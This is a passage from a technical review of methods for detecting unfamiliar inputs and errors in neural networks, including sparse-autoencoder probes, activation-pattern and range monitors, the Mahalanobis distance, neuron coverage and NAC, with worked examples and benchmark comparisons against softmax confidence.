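Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the probes failed because they relied on spurious latents. They asked another language model to rank each probe's eight latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem seems to be that even relevant latents respond differently after the shift.

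Both groups found latents useful for discovering flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of their best latents responded to question marks. It performed well because only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation latent that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. But they could also find this flaw by checking which words most activated an ordinary probe.

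These tests covered probes for properties of a text. Correctness probes, which predict whether the model's answer is right, might behave differently. Smith and colleagues still took the results, and other groups' failures on other tasks, as a reason to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) described the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods it can test on concrete tasks.

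### Whether the learned features are the right ones

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reply that these failures come from the way autoencoders learn features, and do not count against superposition or against looking for sparse features. They also argue that linear probes are vulnerable because a probe can be perfect on familiar combinations of features and fail on a new one, as the zebra in water illustrates.

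By one estimate, if a model represents a million concepts with 100 active at once, a layer needs about 920 neurons for a method that solves for the sparsest explanation of each input, and about 20,000 for a linear method. A typical transformer layer has about 4,000. The comparison is rough because the estimate effectively sets unknown constants in the underlying formulas to 1.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran experiments on artificial data, where they knew the true features. During training, for example, feature 1 might appear with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 would appear together only in the test. Autoencoders did badly on these new combinations. The researchers then replaced the autoencoder's encoder with an algorithm that works out the active features separately for each input. This algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true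 directions, but it did not close the performance gap when given the directions the autoencoder had learned, so the fault lay mainly in the learned directions.

On a standard probing benchmark, a version of their approach with learned directions beat probes on raw activations in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In Gemma-2-2B, it beat a common type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets. These gains are encouraging but don't overturn the 2025 results, because a linear probe handled the shift in Smith and colleagues' test almost perfectly. Superposition can make a linear probe fail on new combinations, but it is still unclear how often this happens in large models.

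In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt the learned directions. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a layer of 100 neurons, with about 20 features active at a time and some features much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Yet the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations, which would normally look like a reasonable result.

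They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests, with an average interpretability score of 0.87 compared with 0.90, and a probing score of 0.69 compared with 0.72. This resembles Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

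Almost all the features the autoencoders recovered in the artificial data were among the most common ones. This matters especially under distribution shift, because a feature that was rare in training may become common in use, and an autoencoder trained on the old data may have no latent for it.

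## Flagging inputs whose activations were rare or absent in training

A runtime monitor checks inputs while a network is in use. It compares each input's activations with a record of the activations that the training data produced, and flags the input if they don't match. This doesn't require a description of what any neuron detects. Such descriptions are hard to write, and one that holds for one dataset can fail on the next.

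A record of exact activations would be useless, since almost no new image reproduces an earlier image's activations exactly. Monitors therefore simplify the activations before storing them. If they simplify too much, almost every input matches the record, so the monitor flags almost none of them.

### On-off patterns

The simplest record keeps one bit per neuron. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, treat a ReLU neuron as on (1) if its output is above zero and off (0) otherwise. A layer with activations of 0.8, 2.1, 0 and 0 has the pattern 1100.

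The monitor is built after training by running the training images through the network again and storing, for each class, the activation patterns of the images that the network classified correctly. When the network later assigns a new image to a class, the monitor warns the user if the image's pattern is not among those stored for that class.

Requiring an exact match is often too strict, so the user can allow a few bits to differ. Suppose the monitor has stored the patterns 1100 and 1110 for "cat", and the network classifies a new image with the pattern 0110 as "cat". This pattern differs from 1110 in one bit and from 1100 in two, so the monitor accepts the image only if the tolerance is at least one bit.

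Raising the tolerance sharply increases the number of patterns the monitor accepts. Four neurons have 16 possible patterns, of which this monitor accepts 2 at tolerance 0, 8 at tolerance 1 and 14 at tolerance 2. In a layer of 40 neurons, a monitor also accepts 40 neighbours of each stored pattern at tolerance 1 and 820 at tolerance 2.

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a branching structure that tests one neuron at a time. Checking a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns are stored. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the class's logit. In the penultimate layer, these are the neurons whose weights for the class are largest in absolute value.

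The monitor was tested on two small networks. One classified MNIST digits, and the monitor covered a layer of 40 neurons. The other classified German traffic signs, and the monitor covered only the stop sign class and a quarter of the neurons in an 84-neuron layer.

| Network | Bits allowed to differ | Share of images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
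| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Traffic signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A higher tolerance gives fewer warnings, and each one is more likely to coincide with an error. The digit network misclassified 1.19% of images overall, so an image flagged at tolerance 2 was about 27 times as likely as the average image to be misclassified.

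However, the monitor also misses more errors as the tolerance rises. Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives the share of all images that were both flagged and misclassified. For the digits, those images make up about 69% of the network's errors at tolerance 0, 37% at tolerance 1 and 16% at tolerance 2. The same calculation doesn't work for the traffic signs, because the monitor covers one class and the published error rate covers all 43.

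All these images came from ordinary validation sets. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a rise in warnings could alert developers to a distribution shift, but they report no results on shifted data.

They also argue that the monitor would be easier to certify for safety than a statistical detector, because a warning always means that no correctly classified training image of that class had a pattern within the tolerance. The network's answer may still be right, however. Even at tolerance 2, the network had classified about two thirds of the flagged digits correctly.

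Later versions relax some of the practical limits. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes one that stores the patterns as plain arrays, without a decision diagram, and compares them on a graphics processor. This version also handles convolutional layers by reducing each channel to one number before converting it to a bit.

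### Minimum and maximum values

An on-off pattern treats activations of 0.1 and 50 as the same. A range monitor keeps some information about magnitude by recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data. It flags an input if any neuron's activation falls outside that neuron's range, so it can catch abnormally strong activations like those that ReAct clips.

The ranges together form a box, most of which may contain no training activations. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five training inputs, whose activations are (1.0, 0.3), (0.6, 0.2), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5). The first neuron ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0. An input with activations (0.9, 0.9) would pass, although none of the five training inputs is near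 it.

Wu and colleagues address this by sorting the training inputs into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. In this example, the first two inputs form one cluster and the last three form another, and (0.9, 0.9) lies outside both boxes. To measure the reduction in space, they divide the original box into 25 equal cells, of which the two smaller boxes touch only 7.

They also draw boxes around the inputs that the network got wrong. The monitor accepts a new input that falls only in the boxes for correct answers, marks it "uncertain" if it falls in both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. If many inputs are uncertain, either the boxes are too big or the layer doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

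Range monitors are prone to false alarms because a single neuron can trigger one. If the ranges come from 50,000 training images, a new image from the same source has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of setting a record high for any given neuron. With 2,048 neurons, that is an average of 0.04 record highs per image, so up to 4% of normal images would raise an alarm. Common remedies are to widen every range by a small margin or to ignore an input's first few violations.

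### A guarantee against some false alarms

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes this problem on an indoor race track, where a network used camera images to choose points for a vehicle to steer towards. Small changes in lighting during the day set off the monitor. The network had enough training data to learn to drive, but the data were too sparse to define what the monitor should treat as normal.

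The solution is to record the range of activations that each training image could have produced if it had been slightly different. The user picks a layer, or the input itself, and a maximum change Δ to each of its values. An algorithm then computes the lowest and highest activation that any such change could cause in each monitored neuron.

For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and a training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so the activation is 0.8. If a and b can each change by up to 0.1, the activation can be as low as 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and as high as 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. A range monitor records 0.5 and 1.1 instead of 0.8. Similarly, an on-off monitor stores both patterns if the activation could fall on either side of the neuron's threshold.

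The monitor provably will not flag an input if every value in the chosen layer is within Δ of its value for some training image. This guarantee rules out only certain false alarms and does not limit how many dangerous inputs the monitor will miss. The calculated bounds also tend to be wider than necessary, especially when many layers separate the change from the monitored neurons, and wide bounds let more inputs through.

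On the track, the best ordinary monitor gave false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version cut this to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one, but doesn't give the detection rates. Some monitors had no false alarms because they hardly ever raised a warning.

Even the lower false-alarm rate, 0.125%, may be too high for a car. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues use 10 images per second as a realistic rate for a driving system. At that speed, a false-alarm rate of 0.62% means one false alarm every 16 seconds on average, and 0.125% means one every 80 seconds.

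### Unusual combinations

Range monitors check neurons one at a time, so they can miss an odd combination of normal values. Clustering helps only if the clusters happen to have the right shape. The Mahalanobis distance deals with combinations directly, by taking into account how neurons vary together:

distance from class c = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the input's activation vector, μ_c is the average activation vector for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies within a class and which neurons rise and fall together. The formula gives the squared distance. The detector computes this for every class and uses the smallest value.

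Suppose two neurons each have an average activation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. An input with activations (2, 2) gets a score of 4.2, while (2, −2) gets 80. Each neuron is two standard deviations from its average in both cases, but the second input scores higher because these neurons almost never deviate this far in opposite directions.

The method assumes that each class's activations follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. Müller and Hein found that both assumptions often fail. In SwinV2, whose activation norms vary widely, the distance mostly tracked the norm. Inputs with small norms got low distances whether they were familiar or not, so the detector accepted unfamiliar images with small norms. It failed 10 of 17 tests on simple artificial images, such as plain black ones.

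Mahalanobis++, the version with rescaled activation vectors, passed all 17. Across the 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, it lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it was the best of the methods tested on 30 of the networks. Results were slightly worse for three networks. Two of these were vision transformers whose activation norms were already well behaved, so rescaling had little to fix.

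The Gaussian assumption also matters for choosing a threshold. About 99.7% of a Gaussian variable's values lie within three standard deviations of its average, but for an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 89%. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend the more cautious figure, since activations may not be Gaussian.

### Neuron coverage, from software testing

A separate line of work started with the question of whether a network's tests are thorough enough. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during its tests, because a bug in a line that never runs will go unnoticed. This measure is nearly useless for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned weights. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input could run 100% of the code in most of the systems they tested while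 activating less than 10% of the neurons.

They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. Their example is a network that separates faces from cars and has neurons for "nose" and "red". If the network mistakes a clown for a car, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal this, because few test images contain a red nose. The example doesn't quite fit their measure, though, because a test set with one pale face and one red car would cover both neurons without including a red nose.

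DeepXplore alters a test input to both activate more neurons and make several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement removes the need for hand labels, because if one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

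The search found thousands of errors in 15 networks, and the inputs it generated had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. Retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%. But these results don't show that higher coverage led to the errors or the improvement, since the search was also designed to find disagreements between networks. Pei and colleagues note that high coverage alone may not produce many errors.

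In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended an earlier study critical of neuron coverage by Yan and colleagues. They used DeepHunter, a tool that makes test images by altering existing ones, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. They took the altered images that raised a network's coverage and were misclassified by it, added them to the training data in stages, and retrained the network at each stage. Coverage went up, but none of their measures of model quality improved steadily with it.

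They then compared retraining on misclassified images that raised coverage with retraining on misclassified images that did not. If coverage matters, the first should produce better networks, but they found no significant difference on any of 11 measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. This suggests that most of the value of such images comes from their being misclassified, although a small benefit from coverage could easily have gone undetected.

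Methods that use gradients to search directly for errors also found significantly more of them than DeepHunter did. However, Yang and colleagues measured quality mainly with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, so their results might not carry over to natural shifts such as a new camera or a new hospital.

*NCCR* (2025) raises the more basic objection that increasing coverage blindly is unreasonable, because different classes activate different shares of a network's neurons. A neuron that stays off for an image may be working correctly.

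### Neuron activation coverage

In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) apply the idea of coverage to the training data instead of the tests. Their method, NAC, measures how often the training data put each neuron in the state that a new input puts it in. If most of these states were rare in training, the input is probably OOD. Some earlier coverage measures divided each neuron's range into sections and counted how many sections the tests reached. NAC also counts how many training images fall in each section.

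The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each neuron's activation into a state between 0 and 1, using a formula explained below.
2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into bins and count how many training images put the neuron in each bin. This gives an estimate of the density κ, which is high for common states and low for rare ones.
3. Turn the density at the new input's state into a coverage score, min(κ, r) / r, where r is a cap.
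4. Average the scores over all the neurons in a layer, and add up the averages if using several layers.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, r is 1, and a new input puts the neurons in states with densities of 2, 0.4 and 0.1. The scores are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.5.

The cap stops one very common state from outweighing several rare ones. Without it, an input with densities of 6, 0.1 and 0.1 would average 2.1 and score higher than an input whose three densities are all 1. With a cap of 1, the first input scores 0.4 and the second scores 1. In practice, Liu and colleagues set the cap as a number of training images. If it is 50, a bin with 20 images scores 0.4 and any bin with 50 or more scores 1.

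NAC can detect gaps within a neuron's training range, which a range monitor can't. If a neuron's state is always near 0.1 or 0.9 in training, a state of 0.5 is within the range but has a density of almost zero. Because NAC averages over neurons, it also doesn't flag an input over a single odd value. But it keeps a separate record for each neuron, so like a range monitor it can't directly detect an unusual combination of common states.

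### The neuron state

The first step is the least obvious, and it turns out to be crucial. A neuron's state does not depend only on its activation. For a neuron with activation z, it is:

state = sigmoid(α × z × g)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), squeezes any number into the interval from 0 to 1, and α controls how steep it is. The g is a gradient. It measures how much a small increase in z would push the network's output probabilities away from uniform, where every class is equally likely. For a neuron in the penultimate layer, it has a simple form:

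g = sum over classes of (weight for the class) × (probability of the class − 1/C)

C is the number of classes. The first neuron of the toy classifier has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for cat. The network gives cat a probability of 0.94, so if the neuron's weights for dog and truck are 0, z × g is 2 × 1.5 × (0.94 − 0.33), or about 1.8. With α = 1, the state is 0.86.

Suppose another image gives this neuron the same activation of 2, but the other neurons' activations differ and the probability of cat is only 0.40. Then z × g is 0.2 and the state is 0.55. The state has changed because the network is less confident. If all the classes were equally likely, g would be zero and every neuron in the layer would have a state of 0.5.

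NAC is therefore partly a measure of output confidence. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters using the last block of a ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the familiar data and iNaturalist photographs as the unfamiliar data. Using raw activations instead of the full state raised the FPR95 from 16.6% to 35.7%.

They also tried every combination of the state's three components: the activation, the neuron's effect on the logits, and how far the output probabilities are from uniform. These results are averages over three OOD datasets.

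| Ingredients of the state | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Activation | 45.7% |
| Effect on the logits | 84.2% |
| Distance of the output from uniform | 59.4% |
| Activation and effect on the logits | 43.4% |
| Activation and distance from uniform | 44.7% |
| Effect on the logits and distance from uniform | 49.3% |
| All three | 26.9% |

No pair does much better than the activation alone, but all three together do far better. So NAC's success is not evidence that rare activations are enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. NAC also measures more than output confidence, since leaving out the activations raises the FPR95 from 26.9% to 49.3%.

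### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Liu and colleagues compared NAC with 21 earlier detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the OOD images were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes from the Places365 dataset. On CIFAR-10, NAC had an average FPR95 of 18.3%, compared with 24.3% for the best earlier method, and an AUROC of 0.946. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 40.1%, compared with 50.7%, and its AUROC was 0.870.

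NAC scored well below its CIFAR-100 average on one dataset, Places365. Its AUROC there was 0.73, compared with 0.93 on the digits, 0.92 on the house numbers and 0.89 on the textures. On the same Places365 images, plain output confidence scored 0.79 and a version of the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83.

Liu and colleagues think the cause is the classifier, which is only 77% accurate on CIFAR-100 and may have less stable neurons. That can't be the full explanation, because 15 of the 21 other detectors did better on Places365 with the same classifier.

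The choice of layers may explain more. Using only the network's last block, NAC had an average AUROC of 0.58 on CIFAR-100, not much better than guessing. Adding the block before it raised this to 0.85. On CIFAR-10, the last block alone gave 0.93. So on CIFAR-100, NAC seems to get most of its information from earlier layers. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, earlier layers were much better at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR photographs than at distinguishing one kind of photograph from another, and Places365 scenes are photographs too.

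Liu and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on harder-to-detect OOD images from CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. NAC still performed best, but only slightly, with an AUROC of 0.909 compared with 0.906 for a method that measures the distance to the nearest training images.

The ImageNet tests used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Averaged over the two networks, NAC had the highest AUROC on all three OOD datasets: 0.951 on iNaturalist, 0.915 on OpenImage-O (a varied set of web photographs) and 0.960 on textures. But it came first in only one of the six individual comparisons, the transformer on textures. With the ResNet-50, ASH, which modifies activations as ReAct does, averaged slightly higher than NAC (0.957 compared with 0.953), but it fell to 0.52 with the transformer. NAC's main advantage on ImageNet was that it worked reasonably well on both networks.

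NAC also takes little data and time to set up. With the ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues needed only 1,000 training images and less than 8 seconds to build the record, while ViM, a strong competitor, took about 18 minutes. Each check is slower when NAC uses several layers, because it has to calculate gradients. Checking the test images took 70 seconds with three layers, compared with 48 seconds for ViM.

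### Sensitivity to settings

NAC has three settings for each layer: the steepness α, the number of bins and the cap. Poor choices can greatly raise its false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, using only the last block, the FPR95 was 23.5% with α at 100, 49.0% at 500 and 92.7% at 1,000. With 1,000 bins instead of 50, the FPR95 rose from 23.5% to 40.4%, presumably because most bins then hold too few training images to give a reliable density. The cap matters less, but a value 50 times too high still raised the FPR95 to 36.7%.

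The best values also vary widely between layers. In the ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues used an α of 3,000 for the last block and 0.01 for the one two blocks earlier. Using four layers means choosing twelve settings.

NAC's settings were chosen using a validation set that included out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which OpenOOD's rules allow. For ImageNet, these images came from OpenImage-O, which was also one of the three test datasets, although no image appeared in both sets. A hospital or car maker would not usually have a sample of the unfamiliar inputs its system will receive. The published results therefore show how well NAC can work when its users know roughly what kinds of unfamiliar inputs to expect.

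### Where NAC ranks now

More recent comparisons don't settle how NAC compares with other methods. Mahalanobis++ did best in Müller and Hein's 2025 test of 44 ImageNet networks, but the test did not include NAC. Comparing scores across papers doesn't settle it either, because the scores depend so much on the network. In Liu and colleagues' test, ReAct was one of the better methods for a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on ImageNet. Müller and Hein tested ReAct on a ResNet-50 with different weights and 81% accuracy, and ReAct accepted 99.4% of the unfamiliar images.

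*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tests a version of NAC for networks that predict a number instead of a class. It compares NAC with two standard ways of estimating uncertainty on ten small tabular datasets. One trains ten networks and measures how much they disagree. The other, called MC dropout, runs one network several times with random neurons switched off. On six of the ten datasets, NAC's score had the highest correlation with whether an input was OOD.

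The OOD inputs in this test were artificial, though, drawn from a distribution centred four standard deviations above the average of the real data, which makes them fairly easy to spot. The researchers also tuned NAC's settings on generated OOD data, an advantage it would not have against an unexpected shift.

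## Whether unusual activations mean wrong answers

Researchers mostly test NAC, the Mahalanobis distance and similar detectors on how well they flag unfamiliar inputs, but people who rely on a network usually want to know which of its answers are wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can identify the wrong answers only if the network mostly fails on unfamiliar inputs and mostly succeeds on familiar ones.

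### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Suppose a network processes 1,000 inputs, of which 200 are shifted. It gets 50 of the shifted inputs wrong, along with 40 of the 800 familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 200 shifted inputs. It catches 50 of the 90 errors, misses the other 40, and discards 150 correct answers. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 9% to 5%. A perfect failure detector would reject only the 90 wrong answers.

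The OOD detector has an AUROC of 1 for detecting shifted inputs but only 0.70 for detecting errors. The AUROC for detecting errors depends on how often the network fails on the shifted inputs, as the table shows. The number of errors on familiar inputs stays at 40 throughout.

| Errors on the 200 shifted inputs | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 of 50 | 190 | 0.50 |
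| 50 | 50 of 90 | 150 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 200 of 240 | 0 | 0.92 |

The first row could describe a harmless change in lighting. The network is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of input, so using the detector is no better than rejecting 200 inputs at random. The last row describes objects from new classes, so every answer the network can give for them is wrong. Even then, the detector misses the errors on familiar inputs.

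In medical image segmentation, a network outlines an organ or tumour on a scan, and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 100. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports that distribution shifts lowered Dice scores on average, but networks still segmented some shifted scans well. They also failed on some familiar scans, especially in the Covid and kidney tumour datasets.

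Distribution shift can also make a failure detector look better than it is. In the prostate scans used by *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026), the segmentations had a Dice score of 18 at one shifted hospital and 89 at another. When scans from all the hospitals are pooled, a distance score that only separates the worse hospital from the others will appear to detect failures. Two of the distance scores did better on the pooled scans than within each hospital, which suggests that they were partly separating hospitals. Such a score would be little help to a doctor at the worse hospital, because it would flag nearly every scan there.

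### Comparisons with output confidence

Jaeger and colleagues compared failure detectors from four fields that had mostly run separate tests: misclassification detection, OOD detection, uncertainty estimation and selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. The test inputs included ordinary images, corrupted images, new subclasses of familiar classes and entirely new classes. No method beat softmax confidence on all of these types of input.

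Their measure, AURC, combines the classifier's accuracy with how well the detector ranks its answers. Suppose a detector ranks four answers from most to least trustworthy, and only the third is wrong. As the user accepts one more answer at a time, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is their average, 0.146. If the detector had ranked the wrong answer last, the AURC would be 0.0625, the lowest possible with one error in four.

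Combining classifier accuracy and error detection in one score makes sense for comparing whole systems, since some methods require retraining the classifier and may change its accuracy. But a combined score can also make a detector look better when only the classifier has improved. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, therefore used AUROC and kept the classifier the same where they could. They compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. None consistently beat softmax confidence, and the same was true of the scores they retested on two other network designs.

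One of the nine, TrustScore, uses activations directly. It measures how far an input's penultimate-layer activations are from those of the nearest training example in the predicted class and the nearest in any other class, then divides the second distance by the first. A ratio below 1 means the input is closer to another class. TrustScore worked well on some datasets but did much worse than confidence on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes were less clearly separated in the network's activations.

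Bernhardt and colleagues studied errors on familiar kinds of input, so their results provide little evidence about large shifts. They also show why a badly calibrated network can still have useful confidence scores. In a simulation, one model's confidence was the true probability p that each answer was right, and another's was 0.9 + 0.1p. The second model was badly overconfident, since it gave 95% confidence to answers that were right half the time. But the models ranked their answers in the same order, so both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

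Softmax confidence was the best baseline in these tests, but it was far from reliable. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every medical dataset, but at a threshold that wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, it missed a large share of the errors on most of them.

Later medical benchmarks found no reliable replacement. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) tested confidence scores on four biomedical datasets under image corruption, unseen variants of disease and changes of scanner or clinic. None of the leading scores reliably prevented silent failures, which are wrong answers given high confidence scores. *FailCatcher* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that includes images from outside the original collections and scores based on distances between activations. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*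 (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports that no single score dominated on that benchmark. Activations may therefore still help in particular settings, but this result gives no reason to prefer them in general.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) made a larger comparison on ImageNet, testing 19 existing scores, including several familiar OOD detectors, on 77 shifted test sets. Seventy-five of the sets use 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks often misclassify, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The table gives the average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones.

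| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| ReAct | 0.771 | 0.790 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |

Mahalanobis++ was the best OOD detector on most networks in Müller and Hein's test. Here, on ViT-B/16, it was worse than guessing, which means its scores tended to mark wrong answers as more typical than right ones. None of the 19 scores beat confidence on all three networks. These results, from newer detectors and networks, support Jaeger and colleagues' conclusion, although corrupted images dominate the averages.

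Combining an activation-based score with confidence can make error detection worse than using confidence alone. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured how far each image's penultimate-layer activations were from the average for the predicted class. For detecting errors, this distance had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence. A logistic regression that combined the distance with confidence and entropy (how spread out the class probabilities are) scored 0.881. Without the distance, it scored 0.924.

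Gogulapati used 1,000 labelled images to set thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, with a statistical guarantee for new images from the same source. Entropy alone accepted 84.8% of test images, and entropy combined with distance accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no threshold for the combination met the guarantee. The experiment used a single training run and no shifted data, so it shows only that adding a signal can do harm.

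### Why distance can miss unfamiliar inputs

The comparisons so far concern errors, but Li and colleagues argue that distance between activations is also an unreliable guide to whether an input is OOD. An input can be new without having unusual activations, and the activations that would show it is new may be too few to change the distance much.

A network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) illustrates the first problem. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped heavily.

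If images of a dog and a cat produce identical activations, any score computed from those activations will be the same for both, so no threshold can reject the dog and accept the cat. Adding softmax confidence doesn't help, because the network computes its logits from the same activations. If the network has no label for dogs, its prediction for the dog is also wrong, so this is a problem for failure detection too.

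Li and colleagues estimated the size of this problem using an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the penultimate activations of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector is not trained on examples of the OOD inputs it will receive. Even with this advantage, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from the harder sets of new classes. The researchers treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as an error that no detector based on those activations can remove.

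The gap is better treated as an estimate than as a strict limit. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and earlier layers may keep information that the penultimate layer has lost, as they seemed to for house numbers in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But if a layer represents two inputs identically, no detector using only that layer can tell them apart.

The second problem arises when the network represents the difference, but many unrelated neurons also contribute to the distance. Suppose a layer has 100 independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class raises the average activation of one neuron by 3. That neuron alone would separate the new class from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.98. But the squared distance from the average is about 100 for a familiar image, with a standard deviation of about 14. The new class adds only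 9 on average, so a detector that uses the full distance has an AUROC of about 0.67.

To see how much this matters in real networks, Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of activations that best detected a particular OOD dataset. This improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them in advance requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

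A more accurate description of the familiar data doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which treats every neuron as independent and equally variable. At each step, the result described the familiar ImageNet activations less well but detected OOD images better.

### Larger models and combined scores

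A larger network trained on more varied data learns more features, so it should confuse fewer new objects with familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that this happens, but slowly. Even the oracle had an error of over 5% on a hard set of new ImageNet-like classes when it used their largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet images. The best of six ordinary detectors performed well below the oracle at every model size. Much of that gap disappeared when the researchers used the OOD data to choose the relevant activations, which suggests that irrelevant neurons are still a problem in larger models.

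Combining a distance with confidence gave inconsistent results, although a distance could catch some inputs that confidence misses. Li and colleagues added a standardized Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence. The sum beat either score alone on texture images for some models but had no clear advantage on two other OOD datasets. ViM, a more elaborate combination, was also inconsistent.

They also tested training methods meant to help, including outlier exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outside images. It improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A hospital that needs a network to work with images from a new scanner might therefore lose more than it gains.

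Another option is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They recommend this approach only where the training examples represent the inputs the network will receive, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic, for example in autonomous driving.

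### Faulty benchmarks and the gap that remains

Some of the poor results for OOD detectors come from mistakes in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports one in a test on scanned documents. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the classifier had trained on memos and the detector's record of familiar activations included them. It therefore penalized detectors for correctly treating memos as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.555, and a detector that disturbed parts of the network and measured its response scored 0.326, well below chance.

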